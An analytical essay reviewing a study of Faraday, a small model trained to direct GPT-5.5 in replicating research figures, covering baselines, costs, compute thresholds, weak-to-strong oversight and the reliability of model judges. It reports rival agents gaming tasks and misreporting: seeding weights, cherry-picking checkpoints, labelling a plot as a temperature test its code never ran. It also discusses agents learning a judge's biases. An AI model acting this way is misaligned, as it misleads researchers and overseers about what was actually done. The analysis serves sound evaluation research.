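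When Faraday's coding agent tried to build the network by hand, Faraday stopped it and worked out a training procedure that succeeded. GPT-5.5, working alone, trained its network, but it chose starting weights that pushed the network towards the right behaviour, added extra training objectives, and picked a saved version from a moment in training when the output looked right. Even if the resulting figure looked convincing, it was poor evidence that a network can learn precise timing, because GPT-5.5 had supplied part of the solution.

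The second example is the Darwin-Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code. It keeps an archive of the resulting versions and builds new ones from them. The missing figure shows whether the improvements found this way also help with other language models, programming languages and sets of tasks. An agent has to run the search and find some improvements before it can test this properly.

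Faraday built a small version of the search, with an archive of altered agents, and then tested the best one in the new settings. The baseline skipped the search, wrote an "improved" agent directly, and tested it as if the system had discovered it. That doesn't answer the paper's question, which is whether improvements found by trial and error in one setting are too specific to help in another. A language model can write a coding agent using general good practice, which would be likely to work in many settings.

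Both tasks were in the training set, so Faraday could have learned from practice that such shortcuts score badly. A held-out task is therefore a more informative example. It comes from a paper on GNoME, a project that used machine learning to search for new materials. The figure shows that models trained on more data are better at predicting the forces between atoms in unfamiliar materials. Faraday repeated the experiment five times for each amount of training data and reported how much the results varied. The best GPT-5.5 run did the experiment once for each amount.

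The GNoME figure also tests whether a model trained on low-temperature simulations of materials still works at high temperature. Faraday ran this test. GPT-5.5 labelled its plot as if it had too, but its code generated both datasets the same way, with no setting for temperature.

These runs show real differences in method, but they are the ones where Faraday's lead was greatest. On average, the judge rated Faraday's implementations of the training tasks about as faithful as Opus 4.8's, so Opus 4.8 can't have taken such shortcuts much more often than Faraday. In a separate comparison, human experts mostly agreed with the judge, but that comparison also covered only runs in which the judge had rated Faraday well ahead.

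Falck and colleagues also tracked Faraday's progress within runs. They took nine random held-out tasks, chose the best of Faraday's eight runs on each, and had the judge score every version of the figure. The best score so far rose in steps, which they interpret as Faraday building on its own discoveries. But a running best score can never fall, and choosing the best of eight runs favours those that improved. Without the same graph for the other agents, it isn't clear that this pattern is specific to Faraday.

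Researchers who wrote four of the papers each looked at Faraday's version of one of their own figures, and their assessments were more mixed. One said its implementation followed an equation in the paper more closely, and another praised its "nice and clever toy task design". They also criticised unnecessarily convoluted code and a badly written paragraph, and one thought the problem Faraday had chosen for its smaller experiment was "probably too easy". An experiment can follow the method exactly and still fail to test the claim if the problem is too easy.

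## Did a small model really beat larger ones, and why would that matter?

Faraday outscored two larger models, but one of them, GPT-5.5, wrote its code. So the result is weak evidence of what a 27-billion-parameter model can do by itself. It is better evidence that a small model can learn to use a large one to get better results than the large one gets alone.

### How Faraday uses GPT-5.5

Falck and colleagues instruct Faraday to act as "a researcher, not a coder" and forbid it to write code. Faraday sends requests in plain English to GPT-5.5, which does the programming in Codex. They call this arrangement "coding agent as a tool".

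GPT-5.5 works in the same folder but doesn't automatically receive the task or Faraday's reasoning, so Faraday has to include the necessary background in its requests, including which graphics chip is available. Faraday gets back a transcript of GPT-5.5's messages, commands and command output. It can then continue the same session, start a new one or run several at once.

Falck and colleagues take their estimate of GPT-5.5's size, 5 trillion parameters, from Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which infers a model's size from how much factual knowledge it can recall. The method is indirect, since what a model can recall also depends on its training data. On that estimate, GPT-5.5 is about 185 times as large as Faraday. Falck and colleagues describe the gap as "at least two orders of magnitude" in their paper and "several orders of magnitude" in their announcement, and the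 estimate fits the paper's wording better.

### What each part contributes

Having a small model direct GPT-5.5 doesn't by itself explain Faraday's lead. The untrained Qwen3.6-27B had the same harness and coding tool but came last, below GPT-5.5 working alone. So its direction made GPT-5.5's results worse, perhaps because it misread papers or left things out of its requests. Training reversed this, producing an average lead of 8% on the held-out tasks.

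Falck and colleagues also trained the same Qwen model to do its own coding. After the same number of training steps, it earned lower rewards than Faraday, even though it had 60 minutes per run and Faraday had 30 at that stage. Its training collapsed after about 300 steps. Falck and colleagues suggest that the performance of a model this size peaks at a lower level when it must write the code itself.

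That may be true, but a run that collapsed doesn't show how good the model could have become. The coding version also started with the settings from the last stage of Faraday's training, which Faraday reached only after several hundred steps. Falck and colleagues report no test scores comparing the coding version with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so their one attempt at a small model working alone gives no evidence that such a model could beat larger ones.

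The choice of coding tool matters too. For most of its training, Faraday worked with GPT-5.4 mini, a weaker model than GPT-5.5. Falck and colleagues ran the last version that had worked only with GPT-5.4 mini on the held-out tasks, four times per task with each tool. It scored higher on average with GPT-5.5.

This shows that Faraday's way of directing a coder isn't specific to the model it trained with, at least among OpenAI's models. It also confirms that part of Faraday's score comes from the tool. Falck and colleagues would also have to report GPT-5.4 mini's score on its own to show whether Faraday helps a weak coder as much as a strong one.

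### Was the comparison fair?

The most useful missing run would use Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 as the director in Faraday's harness and GPT-5.5 as the coding tool. Training may have taught Faraday something that the large models lack, or any capable model may do better when it plans in one conversation and leaves the coding to another. The untrained Qwen's low score doesn't rule out the second explanation, because that model may be too weak to direct.

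The agents all got the same task description, including the rules against faking results, but their other instructions differed. Faraday's harness added advice to plan first, keep each request small, change course quickly when an approach fails and watch the time. Opus 4.8 had Claude Code's standard prompt and GPT-5.5 had Codex's, each with one added line telling the agent to read the task and complete it.

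Better instructions did little to close the gap. Opus 4.8 wrote a prompt for GPT-5.5 over 24 rounds. In each round, GPT-5.5 made eight runs on each of ten training tasks, and Opus 4.8 then revised the prompt using the records of all the runs so far and the judge's feedback. The final prompt is long and has specific instructions, such as to list every panel and constant in the missing figure before coding, and to run at least a small piece of the real experiment when the whole is too big.

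Falck and colleagues conclude that prompting doesn't seem able to achieve what training did. Their evidence is one prompt search with about 1,900 runs, compared with about 53,000 in Faraday's training. The resulting prompt contains no suggestion to separate planning from coding. They also didn't try a prompt search with Opus 4.8, the stronger rival.

A larger imbalance is that Faraday was trained on this kind of task, with this kind of marking, while its rivals are general-purpose models without that training. The comparison is still fair for choosing an agent to replicate figures. But it doesn't show that size matters little, because a larger model with the same training might do better. Falck and colleagues expect it would have "a much stronger set of foundational capabilities". They had no access to the weights of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, but training a larger open-weight model as the director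 would have tested this, though at considerable expense.

It is also unclear whether the agents used similar amounts of computing. GPT-5.5 worked at extra-high thinking effort both alone and for Faraday, but Falck and colleagues report neither the tokens nor the cost per run. The harness limits how much text the coding tool can produce for Faraday, but the published prompt has a placeholder where the number should be. Runs under the one-hour limit can still differ in cost, because Faraday can run several coding sessions at once. Extra spending may have raised accuracy in Kohler and colleagues' comparison of harnesses, and it might also explain some of Faraday's lead.

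Stronger models than Opus 4.8 have also come out. Falck and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to label moments of insight in Faraday's runs, so a newer Anthropic model was available before they published. Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed, and Opus 5.5 did far better than Opus 4.8 in Jaffe and Sherburn's test of experimental design. Faraday's small lead over Opus 4.8 doesn't show how it would compare with these newer models.

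Faraday could use a newer model as its coding tool, and Falck and colleagues hope this will let one trained director keep up with frontier models, at least for a while. This works only as long as the director improves the coding agent's results. GPT-5.5 already performs worse when the untrained Qwen directs it, and a future coding agent might plan so well that Faraday would make its results worse too.

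### Other small models that beat large ones

Other teams have reported similar wins, some with comparisons that are missing for Faraday. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao et al., 2025) describes Orchestrator, an 8-billion-parameter model trained at NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong. It solves problems by calling web search, a code interpreter and other language models, including GPT-5. The training rewarded correct answers and penalised cost and delay.

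They tested it on three public benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has very hard questions from many subjects; FRAMES, which tests factual reasoning; and τ²-Bench, in which an agent must call software functions correctly. They also tried larger, untrained models as directors with the same tools. The costs below are averages per question for HLE and FRAMES, in US cents.

| Director | Can call other models | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost |
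|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 34.6% | 72.8% | 76.8% | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | No | 4.7% | 26.5% | 40.7% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Yes | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 |
| Orchestrator (Qwen3-8B, trained) | Yes | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 |

The pattern is the same as Faraday's. On all three benchmarks, the untrained small director did worse than GPT-5 working without other models, and training put it ahead. Most of the small model's score came from the models it called, though. On HLE, access to them raised the untrained Qwen's score by 26 points, and training added another 6.5.

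The large directors had mixed results. GPT-5 did much worse when it could call other models, which Su and colleagues attribute to its tendency to pass work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. Opus 4.1 came within four points of Orchestrator on every benchmark, but cost nearly six times as much. So in the missing run with Faraday's harness, a large director could do better or worse than the small one.

Orchestrator's lead over GPT-5 is only two to three points. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 84.2% on τ²-Bench, which would beat Orchestrator, but Su and colleagues couldn't reproduce that score. When they replaced the models that Orchestrator could call with ones it hadn't trained with, mainly Claude models instead of GPT-5, its HLE score fell to 22.0%. That was still the highest score of any model directing those tools.

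*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) presents a 7-billion-parameter model that directs other models. The Conductor, developed mainly at the Japanese company Sakana AI, writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step sets a subtask, assigns it to a model and lists which earlier answers that model receives. For a programming problem, one model might work out an algorithm and another turn it into code. The available models include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several smaller open-weight ones.

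The Conductor averaged 77.3% over seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5 alone. On the three benchmarks it hadn't trained for, the Conductor beat the best single model by 9.6 points when Nielsen and colleagues limited how much the models could reason and write, and by 4.3 points without those limits. A model that directs others may help partly by giving a problem several attempts, which matters less if a single model can think for longer.

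Extra attempts don't seem to fully explain the Conductor's advantage. When Nielsen and colleagues let each model revise its own answer up to five times, the Conductor still did better. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter version, which learned to pick the same models as the larger Conductor but scored lower because it gave them worse instructions. So the Conductor's size matters somewhat, even when a large model does most of the work.

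In a Stanford study, *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 12 tasks from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Working alone, the small model did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on nine of the 12, including one for which Claude never produced a valid entry, even though Claude ran in a harness designed for such tasks. The small model's average improvement over Claude was 22%.

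However, Yang and colleagues trained the model separately on each task, for one to three days on eight GPUs, and used its score on the task's test data as the reward. They reported the best of 128 attempts on the same test data. They had also picked the 12 tasks from a set of 75 because the model could already produce a valid entry for them before this training. The result shows that a small model can become very good at one task when it is trained on that task's test scores. Faraday's held-out tasks are a harder test, because Faraday had to apply what it learned to papers it hadn't practised on.

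A later paper, *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), uses a 4-billion-parameter model on the same benchmark. But its baseline is ordinary reinforcement learning on the same small model, so it adds no evidence about how small models compare with larger ones.

In all these cases, as with Faraday, the team that trained the small model also ran the test. The other teams, however, used benchmarks that someone else had built, and most of the tasks in those benchmarks have a definite answer or a numerical score.

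### Cost and access

A small model that still needs a large one could make research agents cheaper if it uses the large one sparingly. Orchestrator called GPT-5 in only about 40% of its steps on τ²-Bench, and its average cost on the other two benchmarks was less than a third of GPT-5's. It kept costs down because its training penalised spending and it had cheaper models to choose from. Faraday's reward has no penalty for cost, and its only coding tool in the main tests was GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, so Faraday could easily cost more than GPT-5.5 alone.

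Training also costs money. A judge scored each of Faraday's training runs once at first and three times later on, which took about 80,000 judging sessions of up to ten minutes each, on top of the coding agent's work. Falck and colleagues kept the cost down by using GPT-5.4 mini as the coding agent for more than half of the steps. The training might pay off for a service that checks tens of thousands of papers, but hardly for a lab that wants to replicate a few dozen. A small model that worked alone would save much more, because there would be no large model to pay for during a run.

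Wider access depends more on the small model working alone. A university could download Qwen3.6-27B and run it on its own hardware. But the announcement by Falck and colleagues links only to the paper, not to Faraday's weights or code. Even with the weights, a user would need paid access to GPT-5.5 to get the reported scores, and OpenAI could raise the price, restrict the model's use or withdraw it. Nielsen and colleagues warn that their own method's reliance on expensive models might worsen economic divides.

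A small model could also direct open-weight models. After some further training, the Conductor beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% while directing only open-weight models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. However, this was under the restricted budgets, and Sonnet 4 wasn't the strongest rival. Falck and colleagues report no such test for Faraday.

### Rules based on training compute

Some laws single out AI models by how much computing went into training them. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common approximation for the number of operations is

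C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trained on. With 27 billion parameters, C reaches 10²⁵ only when D is about 62 trillion tokens. A model of Faraday's size can therefore train on a huge amount of text and stay below the threshold. If one matched the largest models by itself, the threshold would miss a highly capable system.

Faraday isn't such a case, because a rule that covers GPT-5.5 still covers the most capable part of the system. But the rule could miss the combination if OpenAI assessed GPT-5.5 before release and another company then trained a small director that got more out of it. The 3-billion-parameter model that Yang and colleagues trained did work alone, but it was specialised in one Kaggle task, and these laws are meant for broadly capable models.

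### What safety tests might miss

Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, and they need to know what users could get a model to do with some extra effort. Further training can change this a great deal, as it did for Qwen on Replica. Anyone can train an open-weight model this way after its release, when the developer can no longer take it back.

This concern applies even if the small model doesn't work alone. Inherent got better results from GPT-5.5 without access to its weights, by training a different model to direct it. A developer that tests only its own model in its own harness would miss that gain.

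Rewriting the prompt is an easy way to look for abilities that a model doesn't show at first. Here, the failed prompt search would have led testers to think that GPT-5.5 had little room for improvement, and they would have had to train a director to find out otherwise. The missed gain was modest, however, and it was in replicating figures. Dangerous abilities may respond to training more or less strongly.

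### Weaker models supervising stronger ones

AI systems may eventually do work that people can't check unaided. One proposal is to have weaker but more trusted models supervise stronger ones. This requires a small model to work with a large one, so Faraday's use of GPT-5.5 is not a drawback for this purpose. Falck and colleagues describe their results as "successful oversight of a more powerful model by a less powerful one". They add that people can read all of Faraday's reasoning because it runs on open weights, whereas OpenAI's interface hides GPT-5.5's reasoning.

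The rectangular-pulse task provides some support for this. Faraday rejected its coding agent's shortcut, which would have given a result that looked right but was obtained the wrong way. An overseer has to catch this kind of problem.

But Faraday's training rewarded good replications, which is different from catching a model that hides its mistakes or works towards another goal. Falck and colleagues didn't test it with an uncooperative coding agent. Faraday also learned to supervise using scores from GPT-5.5, the model it was supervising, rather than from weaker models or people. If GPT-5.5 consistently overlooks some kind of error, training could have taught Faraday to overlook it too.

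A more informative test would give Faraday and the untrained Qwen a coding agent that sometimes falsifies its output, and compare how often each notices. Falck and colleagues also point out that the director doesn't have to be the smaller model. If good scientific judgement needs as large a model as good coding does, the best director for GPT-5.5 may be about the same size, and the arrangement would no longer be an example of weak models supervising strong ones.

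## Can a model judge be trusted to grade replications?

Model judges can usually tell a good replication from a bad one, but they make enough mistakes to matter when two agents perform similarly, as Faraday and Opus 4.8 do. When Inherent compared Replica's judge with human experts on tasks chosen to be contentious, the judge and an expert agreed on which of two runs was better about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

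### Two sources of error

A grade can be wrong because the rubric contains the wrong criteria or because the judge applies it badly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, treats these as separate problems. Better judging can't fix a rubric that has the wrong criteria.

The choice of rubric can affect grades much more than the choice of judge. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes a test with 24 correct and 48 flawed reports on weaknesses in test environments. The judge passed from about 4% to 96% of the correct reports, depending on what the rubric required. Using a different model as the judge usually changed the result by only a few points. When a model revised one of the rubrics after seeing correctly labelled reports, its changes included making advice on fixing the weaknesses optional.

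Replica's rubrics carry an extra risk because Opus 4.7 writes them without seeing the missing figure and sometimes has to guess what it shows. Falck and colleagues' sample rubrics include one for another figure from the paper on LSTMs and precise timing. Opus 4.7 inferred from the rest of the paper that this figure compares networks with and without peephole connections, so the rubric gives a plot that shows only the peephole networks 0.5 for visual fidelity. If the guess is wrong, an agent could lose marks for drawing the right figure. The judge has the original figure and might notice the mistake, but it would have to depart from the rubric to correct it.

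A bad rubric and a judge's random mistakes affect every agent that attempts the task, so they don't necessarily favour one of them. Errors that depend on which agent did the work are more serious.

### How accurately judges apply a rubric

In early 2025, Starace and colleagues measured the accuracy of PaperBench's judge. They took partial replications of five papers, some written from scratch and some adapted from the original authors' code, and graded every requirement by hand. They then had several models grade the same requirements one at a time. For each requirement, the judge received the paper, the rubric and the ten files it had ranked most relevant.

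| Judge model | Accuracy | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48% | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 81% | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 83% | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.84 | $830 |

F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that were deserved with the share of deserved passes that the judge gave. Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini as the judge because it was almost as good as o1 at about a twelfth of the price. They considered it a reasonable stand-in for a human grader, though less accurate than an expert. They did not test the judge on submissions designed to fool it, leaving that to later work.

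At 83% accuracy, the judge gets about one requirement in six wrong. It is tempting to think that such errors cancel out over hundreds of requirements, but they generally don't. Suppose the judge is wrong 17% of the time, whether or not the agent met the requirement. An agent that met 20% of the requirements would then score

0.83 × 20% + 0.17 × 80% = 30%

and one that met 40% would score 43%. Both scores are too high, and the gap between the agents has shrunk from 20 points to 13. The real judge may make one kind of mistake more often than the other, which would distort the scores differently.

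These judge models are now old. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) presents RuVerBench, a test made up of 2,458 cases. Each case has a piece of work by an AI system, one criterion and a human label for whether the work met it. The work is a research report in 1,615 cases and the full record of a coding agent's run in the other 843. The coding records are closer to what a replication judge has to read, and they average about 49,000 tokens, seven times the length of the reports.

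Peng and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the work met and its accuracy on criteria the work failed. Plain accuracy would be misleading because the work met the criterion in 698 of the 843 coding cases. A judge that always answered "yes" would be right 83% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

The most accurate model on the reports was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with 94.7% accuracy, and on the coding runs it was GPT-5.4, with 89.4%. People averaged 94.5% and 90.5%, so the best models were about as accurate as people. If anything, the comparison favours the people. Two groups labelled every case, and Peng and colleagues rechecked only their disagreements, so a mistake that both groups made counts as correct.

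Grading in RuVerBench is easier than grading a replication in one important way, though. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were ambiguous or called for a subjective preference, and each remaining criterion has a yes-or-no answer. Replica's judge has to score how faithful an experiment is on a scale from 0 to 1.

Judges mostly erred by accepting partial evidence as meeting a whole criterion or by requiring something the criterion didn't mention. On the coding runs, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be too lenient. The three models' errors overlapped by only about 21% on average, so replacing one good judge with another would change which work gets the wrong grade.

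Asking for several verdicts at once also made judges less accurate. On the coding runs, every model Peng and colleagues tried lost accuracy, often ten points or more, when it had to check four or five criteria together. Replica's judge scores all five dimensions in a single session, but it may lose less accuracy because it can search the files and rerun the code, which the judges in RuVerBench couldn't do.

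Running the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped, but most of the gain came within three to five votes. Voting removes random errors but not those the judge makes every time. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini agreed with itself on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs. That shows consistency but not accuracy, because a judge could misread a criterion the same way each time.

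The evidence closest to Replica comes from *SA-Bench* (2026), which uses GPT-5.5 to score how well an agent's code matches a paper's claims. On a random sample of 200 claims, the judge's score on a five-level scale matched the human assessment about 87% of the time. Many of the disagreements were over whether a core mechanism was incomplete, which earns 0.5, or missing, which earns 0.25. The human checkers were verifying scores the judge had already given, which probably raised agreement.

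### Rubrics written by models

Most of these accuracy figures are for criteria that people wrote. Replica also uses a model to write the criteria, and the evidence that models can do this well is weaker. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap between human-written and model-written rubrics over 1,147 comparisons.

In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write and then apply rubrics for dialogue, chatbot answers and two kinds of summary, a method they call GER-Eval. The models wrote sensible criteria, many of which matched human-written criteria for the same task. They applied their own rubrics fairly consistently, with or without worked examples in the prompt.

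The models' scores agreed with human scores much better on some tasks than on others. When the models graded dialogue using human-written rubrics, their scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with human scores (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). For summaries of biomedical papers, the correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.30. GPT-4o graded those summaries twice, once with worked examples and once without. Its two sets of scores correlated at 0.73 with each other, but only at 0.30 and 0.14 with the human scores.

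Siro and colleagues also gave one model's rubric to the other models. The models agreed well on dialogue but hardly at all on the biomedical summaries, even for criteria as general as relevance. This matters for Replica because Opus 4.7 writes the rubrics and GPT-5.5 applies them. Siro and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which are far weaker than current ones, so their figures don't predict how accurate Replica's judge is. The figures are still a reason to check the judge on technical work.

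In *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied model-written rubrics for reproducing papers, which are almost exactly what Replica uses. They generated rubrics using four methods and two models, then compared them with reference rubrics in meaning and in the resulting scores. The best method produced scores close to the human baseline. However, the model-written rubrics were often too fine-grained, were biased towards high scores and adapted poorly to the paper's field.

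Replica's format should avoid the first problem, because each rubric has only a few broad dimensions, with examples of what earns which score. A bias towards high scores would change the agents' ranking only if it raised some agents' scores more than others'. Poor adaptation to the field may matter more, because all the held-out tasks come from AI-for-science papers, where a general-purpose rubric is more likely to miss what a specialist would check. Falck and colleagues cite this study but don't compare their own rubrics with any written by experts.

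### How often Replica's judge agrees with experts

Falck and colleagues compared the judge directly with human experts, who had a doctorate or were working towards one and earned £150 per task plus bonuses. For each run, the experts had the same main evidence as the judge: the paper, the original figure, the agent's code and a record of the agent's actions. They didn't know which agent had produced which run. In the first of two studies, they ranked six runs of the same task from best to worst.

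Falck and colleagues also included a second judge, which they call the baseline judge. It uses the same model, GPT-5.5, but has no rubric for the particular task, only fixed instructions like those the experts received. Any difference between the two judges therefore comes from the rubric.

To compare rankings, Falck and colleagues use Kendall's tau (τ). Take every possible pair of runs and check whether the two rankings put them in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order and D are in opposite orders, then

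τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical rankings give a τ of 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Since C + D is the total number of pairs, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2. Six runs make 15 pairs. If the rankings agree on nine pairs and disagree on six, τ is (9 − 6)/15, or 0.2, and 60% of the pairs are in the same order.

| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
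|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge with itself | 0.66 | 83% |
| Baseline judge with itself | 0.46 | 73% |
| One expert with another | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge with an expert | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Baseline judge with an expert | 0.15 | about 58% |

The rubric made the judge much more consistent, but barely brought its judgments closer to the experts'. Falck and colleagues put these results under the heading "Rubric judge reliably captures human taste", which is too strong for a judge that beats guessing by about ten percentage points. They acknowledge under the same heading that the judge and the experts disagreed on several tasks.

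Disagreement among the experts seems to explain only part of the judge's low score. The judge agreed with the experts on 60% of pairs, and the experts agreed with one another on 65%. Suppose each expert independently picks the majority's order 77% of the time. Two experts then agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of pairs, as they did here. A judge that always picked the majority's order would agree with a single expert on 77% of pairs. A judge that agrees on only 60% would be picking the majority's order on about two-thirds of pairs. This calculation is rough because it treats every pair as equally hard.

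Falck and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, picking the tasks on which the two judges disagreed most, because cases where the judges agree can't show which is better. This probably lowered the rubric judge's agreement with the experts. When the judges put a pair in opposite orders, one of them must disagree with any given expert, and the rubric judge's mistakes will have caused some of the disagreements between the judges. On ordinary tasks, the rubric judge would probably agree with people more than 60% of the time.

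How much more is unknown, because the study made no comparison on randomly chosen tasks. Falck and colleagues also kept only tasks where the six scores were more spread out than usual, which should have made ranking easier too. All ten tasks came from the training set, so the study didn't test the judge on the AI-for-science papers behind the held-out result.

### Which judge the experts sided with

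Falck and colleagues ran the first study mainly to find out whether the rubric helps. They collected 76 rankings from 19 experts. Of the six runs in each task, four came from different stages of Faraday's training, one from Opus 4.8 and one from GPT-5.5. A pair of runs counted as disputed if the two judges ranked them in opposite orders and each judge scored them more than 0.02 apart.

The experts sided with the rubric judge on 63% of the disputed pairs. If experts sided with both judges equally often, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 11% of the time (p = 0.109). By the usual 5% standard, the study didn't show that the rubric brings the judge closer to human opinion. It may well do so, but ten tasks are too few to be sure of that.

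Even if the rubric judge had clearly won, the comparison would have missed errors that both judges make. Both are GPT-5.5, so if that model overlooks a kind of flaw under both sets of instructions, the judges will agree and the pair won't count as disputed.

There is better evidence that the rubric makes the judge's scores more consistent. Falck and colleagues took 16 groups of eight runs from Faraday's training and had each judge score every run eight times. They measured how much of the variation within a group came from the judge giving the same run different scores. Averaging three scores from the rubric judge reduced this noise as far as averaging eight from the baseline judge. The variance of the baseline judge's noise was therefore about 2.7 times as large, relative to the consistent differences between runs in each judge's scores.

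That is an advantage for training, but noise was already a minor problem when comparing agents. Each agent made eight runs on each of 68 held-out tasks, or 544 runs in total. If random noise typically shifted a single score by 0.1, it would shift the average by only about 0.1/√544, or 0.004.

A judge that is right on only two pairs in three can also identify the better agent over that many runs, as long as its mistakes don't depend on which agent did the work.

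### When the judge puts Faraday well ahead

In the second study, experts ranked one run each from Faraday, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Falck and colleagues used only sets of three runs in which the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 higher than both rivals, and which they thought an expert with a general machine-learning background could assess. They collected 41 rankings from 11 experts, drawing on 29 tasks, 11 of which were held out.

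| Expert's ranking | Share of the 41 rankings | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Faraday above Opus 4.8 | 80% | 50% |
| Faraday above GPT-5.5 | 88% | 50% |
| Faraday above both | 71% (29 rankings) | 33% |

All three results are statistically significant (p < 0.01). So when the judge scores Faraday far ahead, experts usually agree that Faraday did better. Agreement was higher than in the first study, as expected when the gaps are large and the tasks were not chosen for being contentious. Even so, the expert put at least one rival above Faraday in 12 of the 41 rankings.

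The study can't show that experts prefer Faraday on average, because it included only cases where the judge put Faraday far ahead. Suppose two agents are equally good, and each beats the other by at least 0.2 on a tenth of the tasks. Experts who see only one agent's big wins will prefer that agent. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for a larger study on randomly selected tasks.

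The study's cases are also far from typical. Even if Faraday's 6% average lead over Opus 4.8 on the held-out tasks means six percentage points, the 0.2 threshold is more than three times as large. Most of the comparisons behind the headline result must have been closer than the ones the experts saw, and nobody has measured how well the judge does on a random sample of them. The study could usefully have included the opposite cases, in which the judge put Opus 4.8 at least 0.2 ahead. If experts had often preferred Faraday in those cases too, that would suggest the judge underrates Faraday. If they had agreed with the judge, that would at least show the judge can identify good work from either agent.

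### Training and testing on the same judge

The judge that scored Faraday's runs in the final test had also supplied the rewards during training. This could favour Faraday even if the judge is fairly accurate. A score can be split into three parts:

score = quality + bias + noise

Here, quality is the score a panel of careful experts would give the run, and bias is whatever the judge consistently adds or subtracts for other reasons. The judge might give too much credit for a long list of caveats. Averaging over many runs removes most of the noise but not the bias.

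Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, whether the score comes from quality or from the judge's bias. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no chance to learn this judge's preferences. Suppose training gave Faraday a lead over Opus 4.8 of 0.02 from quality and another 0.03 from the judge's bias. The test would show a lead of 0.05, and the scores would not show that more than half of it came from bias.

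Held-out tasks stop an agent from succeeding by remembering the papers it trained on, but they don't solve this problem, because a habit that raises the judge's score on one paper will probably raise it on another. Separating quality from bias requires scores from a human or model judge that wasn't used to train Faraday.

Hiding the rubric keeps the agent from tailoring a run to it, but the agent can still learn from its scores what tends to earn marks. Faraday attempted each training task more than 200 times, and all the rubrics came from one model following one set of instructions, so they have a lot in common.

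In all three published examples, an agent gets full marks for experimental effort if it notices a problem in its first results, fixes it and reruns the experiment. An agent that fails to reproduce part of the claim is also graded leniently if it says so clearly. These are good scientific habits and worth rewarding, but an agent could learn to make a show of them, for example by rerunning an experiment that didn't need it. The judge can read the whole record and rerun the code, which makes crude cheating hard, but it may be less able to tell useful extra work from work done for show.

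A model can learn a judge's grading habits without reading the rubric. While trying to write a better prompt for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 studied the judge's feedback, concluded that a false number in the write-up "halves the write-up score", and put this warning in the prompt. Faraday had less information because it learned only from numerical rewards. The prompt didn't raise GPT-5.5's score by much, which is modest evidence that a few tricks can't easily raise the judge's scores, although training can instil habits that a prompt can't.

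Falck and colleagues suggest that their approach may discourage cheating, because an agent can exploit a fixed test, whereas a judge that reviews the whole run is "a moving target". Such a judge can catch a trick that nobody anticipated. But its preferences don't change much if the same model applies the same rubric every time, and the consistency that makes Replica's judge good for training also makes its biases easier for an agent to learn. Falck and colleagues leave open whether the approach would keep working at a larger scale.

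Some of Faraday's improvement is almost certainly real. Training took the model from last place to first, and the experts in the second study usually preferred its runs when the judge scored them much higher. In the first study, the experts ranked runs from four stages of Faraday's training, so their rankings could have been compared with the judge's scores at each stage. If the scores rose while the rankings stayed flat, that would suggest Faraday was learning to raise its scores without producing better replications. Falck and colleagues don't report this comparison, which would have been complicated by Faraday's switch to a stronger coding tool partway through training.

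### Does GPT-5.5 favour its own work?

GPT-5.5 serves as the judge, as Faraday's coding tool and as one of Faraday's two main rivals. Siro and colleagues cite earlier research finding that language models favour text they generated themselves. GPT-5.5 might similarly prefer code in its own style, or miss an error because it would have made the same one.

This kind of favouritism is unlikely to explain Faraday's lead over GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 produces the plan, the code and the write-up when it works alone in Codex, but only the code when Faraday uses it. A judge that favours GPT-5.5's work should therefore help the Codex baseline at least as much as Faraday, and the 8% lead would, if anything, understate Faraday's advantage.

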